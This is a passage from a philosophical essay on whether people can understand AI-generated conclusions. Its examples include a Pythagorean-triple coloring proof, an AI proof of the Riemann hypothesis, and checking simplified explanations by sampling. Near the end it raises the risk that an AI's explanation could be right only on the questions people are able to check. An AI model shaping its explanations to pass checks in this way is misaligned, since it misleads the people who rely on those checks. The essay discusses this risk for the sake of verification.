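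If the lowest level is enough, the pessimist is almost always wrong, because an AI system can usually offer at least one true sentence about why its conclusion holds. We can do this for the coloring problem. The number 7,825 is the largest member of several triples, including

625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²

7,825 can't be red if 625 and 7,800 are both red, and it can't be blue if 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue. Every coloring of the smaller numbers that avoids single-color triples has at least one red pair and at least one blue pair that form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be either color.

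Someone who has read this can answer a few what-if questions. If we left out 7,825, a coloring would exist. If we went on to 8,000, there would still be none, because extra numbers only add more triples to avoid. But they can't say why a red pair and a blue pair always turn up, or whether leaving out 5,180 instead would have helped. In Wei's terms, they have an explanation but no explanation of why it works.

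This is some understanding, but not much, because they can't say what leaving out a different number would do, even though that is a small change. So the appeal to partial understanding only weakens the pessimist's conclusion, to the claim that people could not understand certain AI conclusions *well*.

How much that matters depends on which questions people will have to answer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, measure understanding by how many correct what-if inferences a person can make and how precise they are, but add that some inferences are more important than others. An engineer who relies on an AI's bridge design needs to know what would happen if the load doubled, but doesn't need to know why the AI chose one of two equally strong bolts.

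Experts sometimes cannot answer questions about their own work. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze was unsure whether one of his proofs was correct. He called it a "very convoluted thing with many moving parts" and found it hard to tell how far the parts would move if he shifted a parameter. He also doubted that he could rebuild the argument in his head. Still, it would be absurd to say that he did not understand his proof at all.

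### Sharing the work with people and tools

The second premise requires one person to hold the whole model. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reject this requirement because they think it doesn't matter whether all the work behind a correct what-if inference takes place in one person's head.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski illustrate this with Thomas Schelling's model of why cities become segregated. Two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard with some empty squares, and any agent who dislikes the mix of neighbors moves to a random empty square. Segregation is easy to predict if every agent wants to be in the majority. More surprisingly, the board also becomes highly segregated if agents object only when their own kind makes up less than a third of their neighborhood, because each move can push another agent below the limit, who then moves too. Nobody could work out in their head exactly when this happens,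 but a researcher with a computer can change the limit and watch the result. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the researcher and the model together understand segregation.

They also think scientific understanding belongs more to communities than to individuals. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) agrees that a group can understand something no single member fully grasps. This helps when a model is large but can be divided into parts. Yu and Jia expect a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups to take billions of steps. Reading a thousand steps an hour, one person would need centuries, but a thousand people could finish within a few years.

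But somebody also has to connect the parts. If a doctor knows that peanuts can cause hives, and a father knows that his son has just eaten some, neither will understand why the son has hives until they talk. In a long human proof, each part establishes something that people working on the other parts can use. The coloring search consists largely of dead ends, so a thousand people who had each read a share of it might have little to tell one another. Working as a group also doesn't help people understand a concept that none of them can form.

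### A person who can ask anything

Suppose Maya can ask an AI any what-if question about a theorem and always get a true answer. With the AI beside her, she would pass every test of understanding made up of such questions. Does she have the ability to answer them, or does she only repeat what the AI tells her?

In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon gives the best case for counting outside help as part of a person's understanding. Most people can't multiply 567 by 843 in their heads, but with pen and paper they get 477,981, and nobody says they can't do arithmetic. Toon then imagines that a friend asks Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, about Dutch roll, a complicated rocking motion that planes go into in turbulence. Barbara remembers the principles but can apply them only by writing down equations and sketching the plane. If the friend asks what would happen with swept-back wings, she can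 work that out on paper too. Toon says Barbara understands Dutch roll, and that the paper is part of how she understands it.

A critic may ask why a whole library wouldn't also count towards understanding if paper does. Tom surely wouldn't understand Dutch roll just by sitting at a computer with the address of an online aeronautics course. Toon answers with conditions from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who require an outside aid to be reliably available, easy to use when needed, and automatically trusted. The course doesn't meet these conditions because Tom would need a long time to work through it.

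Maya, however, meets all these conditions. Her AI is always available, it answers at once, and she trusts it. If the conditions were enough, she would have understood every subject the AI can answer questions about on the day she got access to it, which is very hard to believe.

Barbara does more of the work herself than Maya does. She records her steps on paper, but she decides what each step should be. If someone secretly altered one of her equations, she might well notice that the plane now rolled the wrong way. Maya, however, would repeat a false answer as confidently as a true one if someone altered what the AI told her. Her answers depend on the facts only because the AI's answers do, so she has a long series of testimonies.

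Other accounts of understanding support this verdict. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that practical understanding consists of skills that people have learned and are responsible for having. Having access to information is not enough, since "standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history". Stuart thinks AI can increase people's understanding when they use it to build their own skills.

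Kuorikoski and Ylikoski might say that Maya and the AI understand the theorem together, but they distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Someone who understands Schelling's model knows how the results change with the assumptions and can adapt the model to a new situation. Maya can't do anything like that with the AI. They also suggest comparing the inferences people can make with and without an aid. Barbara would still know the principles of flight without paper, while Maya would have only the answers she remembered if she lost the AI.

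Maya could do better by predicting each answer before she asks for it. If her predictions improved, including on kinds of questions she had not asked before, she would be learning what the theorem depends on. If they never improved after years of trying, that would be some evidence that the theorem is beyond her understanding.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

A model of what p depends on usually doesn't have to contain everything in the derivation of p. The third premise seems most plausible if we assume that it must. Strevens points out that biologists' assumption of random mating sometimes makes no difference to what they want to explain. In those cases the assumption does no harm and makes the model easier to understand. He also sees no failure of grasp in people who can work out the forces on a sliding block in any setup but, like Newton, can't say why solid objects are rigid.

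The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld goes further and treats understanding as a kind of compression. As Wei summarizes this approach, a person who understands something has a compact representation of it, from which they can recover the information that matters. But a representation can be too compact. The statement that a forest burned because of lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line is short and probably true, but it leaves out which of the four started the fire. On this view, a conclusion is beyond human understanding only if every account short enough for people to use leaves out too much.

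Mathematicians use notation and definitions to compress their subject. A million takes a million strokes to write in tally marks but only seven digits in ordinary notation, and definitions that build on other definitions save space in the same way. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this effect in mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. If we replaced every defined term with what it stands for, the longest entry would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. With the definitions in place, entries are about equally long however many layers of earlier definitions they rest on. People can read and use these entries, so even an extremely long derivation does not show that a result is beyond human understanding.

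Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is the small part of all possible mathematics that can be compressed like this. An AI might explore mathematics outside that part. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that AI systems can't handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps either, even if they are a billion times faster than people. They too will have to look for results that compress well, which are also the ones people are most likely to be able to explain.

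This makes the pessimist's prediction less likely for most results but does not rule it out for all of them. A proof might need a trillion steps and have no shorter version, so that only a computer could get through it. The coloring theorem may be a real example.

### Nonexistent, undiscovered or unteachable

Someone who says that an AI's conclusion has no explanation people could understand may mean that no short explanation exists, that nobody has found one, or that nobody could teach it. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the first and third would make the conclusion permanently incomprehensible.

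The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a missing explanation can begin to appear. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the original code filled 175,188 files, only one of which had any comments. Volunteers used automated tools to look for unused code, but could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled. Within days, researchers at Anthropic had rewritten the code in 76,000 lines with Claude's help, so the volunteers' result was a poor guide to how short the proof could get.

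The proof's original length was partly a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted to making it long on purpose because he found big numbers funny, and said "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

The researchers also released a version for human readers, with documentation and a guide to the code. It is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact version.

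There is some evidence that AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved every repeated piece once and reused it. The proofs in mathlib achieved 73% of this possible compression, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. Among proofs that called no automated tools, the figures were 86% and 55%. The intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

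Part of the difference may come from the reviewers who polish mathlib's proofs before accepting them. Reusing repeated pieces also usually saves little, since it could halve only about 2% of the proofs in mathlib. Aryal's results suggest that proofs can often be shortened, but they don't show whether there is an explanation that people could follow.

Showing that no short explanation exists is much harder. Someone would have to prove that every accurate account is longer than a certain length. The theorems that Yu and Jia mention apply only within a given formal system, and a statement whose shortest proof is enormous in one system may have a short proof in a stronger one. No general method exists for finding the shortest description of something, either. For most conclusions, the best evidence would be that people and AI systems had searched long and hard for a short explanation without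 finding one.

An explanation might also exist and still be impossible to teach. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have been taught an AI's discovery can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. It also notes that a mathematician and an experimental biologist may need different explanations. Showing that nobody can learn something would therefore require many able learners, several ways of teaching and a great deal of time. The four grandmasters' scores went up even though they had limited time and no explanations in words.

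So far, the evidence about AI proofs mostly shows that people have not yet found good explanations for them. But an explanation found in ten years is no more useful than none to someone who has to act on a conclusion next week.

### Checking a simplified explanation

If people can understand a conclusion only through a simplified account, they depend on whoever decided what to leave out. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that ordinary language can make an argument persuasive without making it valid. An expert can check the simplified account against the full derivation, but most learners can't, because the derivation is too hard for them, which is why they needed the simplified account.

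But they can often test some of what it implies. A reader of Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample can use it to predict how many inputs lead to a particular output, then check the prediction by calculation. In the coloring problem, someone who doubts that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored can ask for a coloring and check the triples one at a time, which is tedious but requires only arithmetic. There is no equally simple check that the numbers up to 7,825 can't be colored, because no single example can show that, and we may need the whole search.

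A fairly small number of checks can reveal a lot. Suppose a simplified explanation gives the wrong answer to 10% of the what-if questions a learner might ask. If she picks 20 of them at random and checks the answers, the chance that she finds at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

With 50 questions, it is over 99%. But if only 1% of the answers are wrong, 50 checks will miss every mistake about 60% of the time.

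Yu and Jia object that sampling gives almost no assurance about enormous machine proofs, because even billions of samples cover only a negligible fraction of the cases. They are right about proofs, since a single bad case invalidates one, but an explanation can still be good if it gives a few wrong answers. How well we can estimate how often it is wrong depends on the number of answers we check, not on what fraction of all possible answers they make up.

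The learner should choose the questions herself, after the AI has committed to an explanation. Otherwise the explanation might resemble Hitchcock and Woodward's doctored version of Galileo's law, which is right only for the heights it was made to fit. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if developers trained an AI on the kinds of questions that people can check.

She also has to choose from the questions whose answers she can check, and the mistakes may be concentrated among the ones she can't. She could ask a second AI about those, but *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that a check should not rest entirely on the systems it is meant to check. If both systems learned from similar data, they may well make the same mistakes, and she would have no way of noticing.
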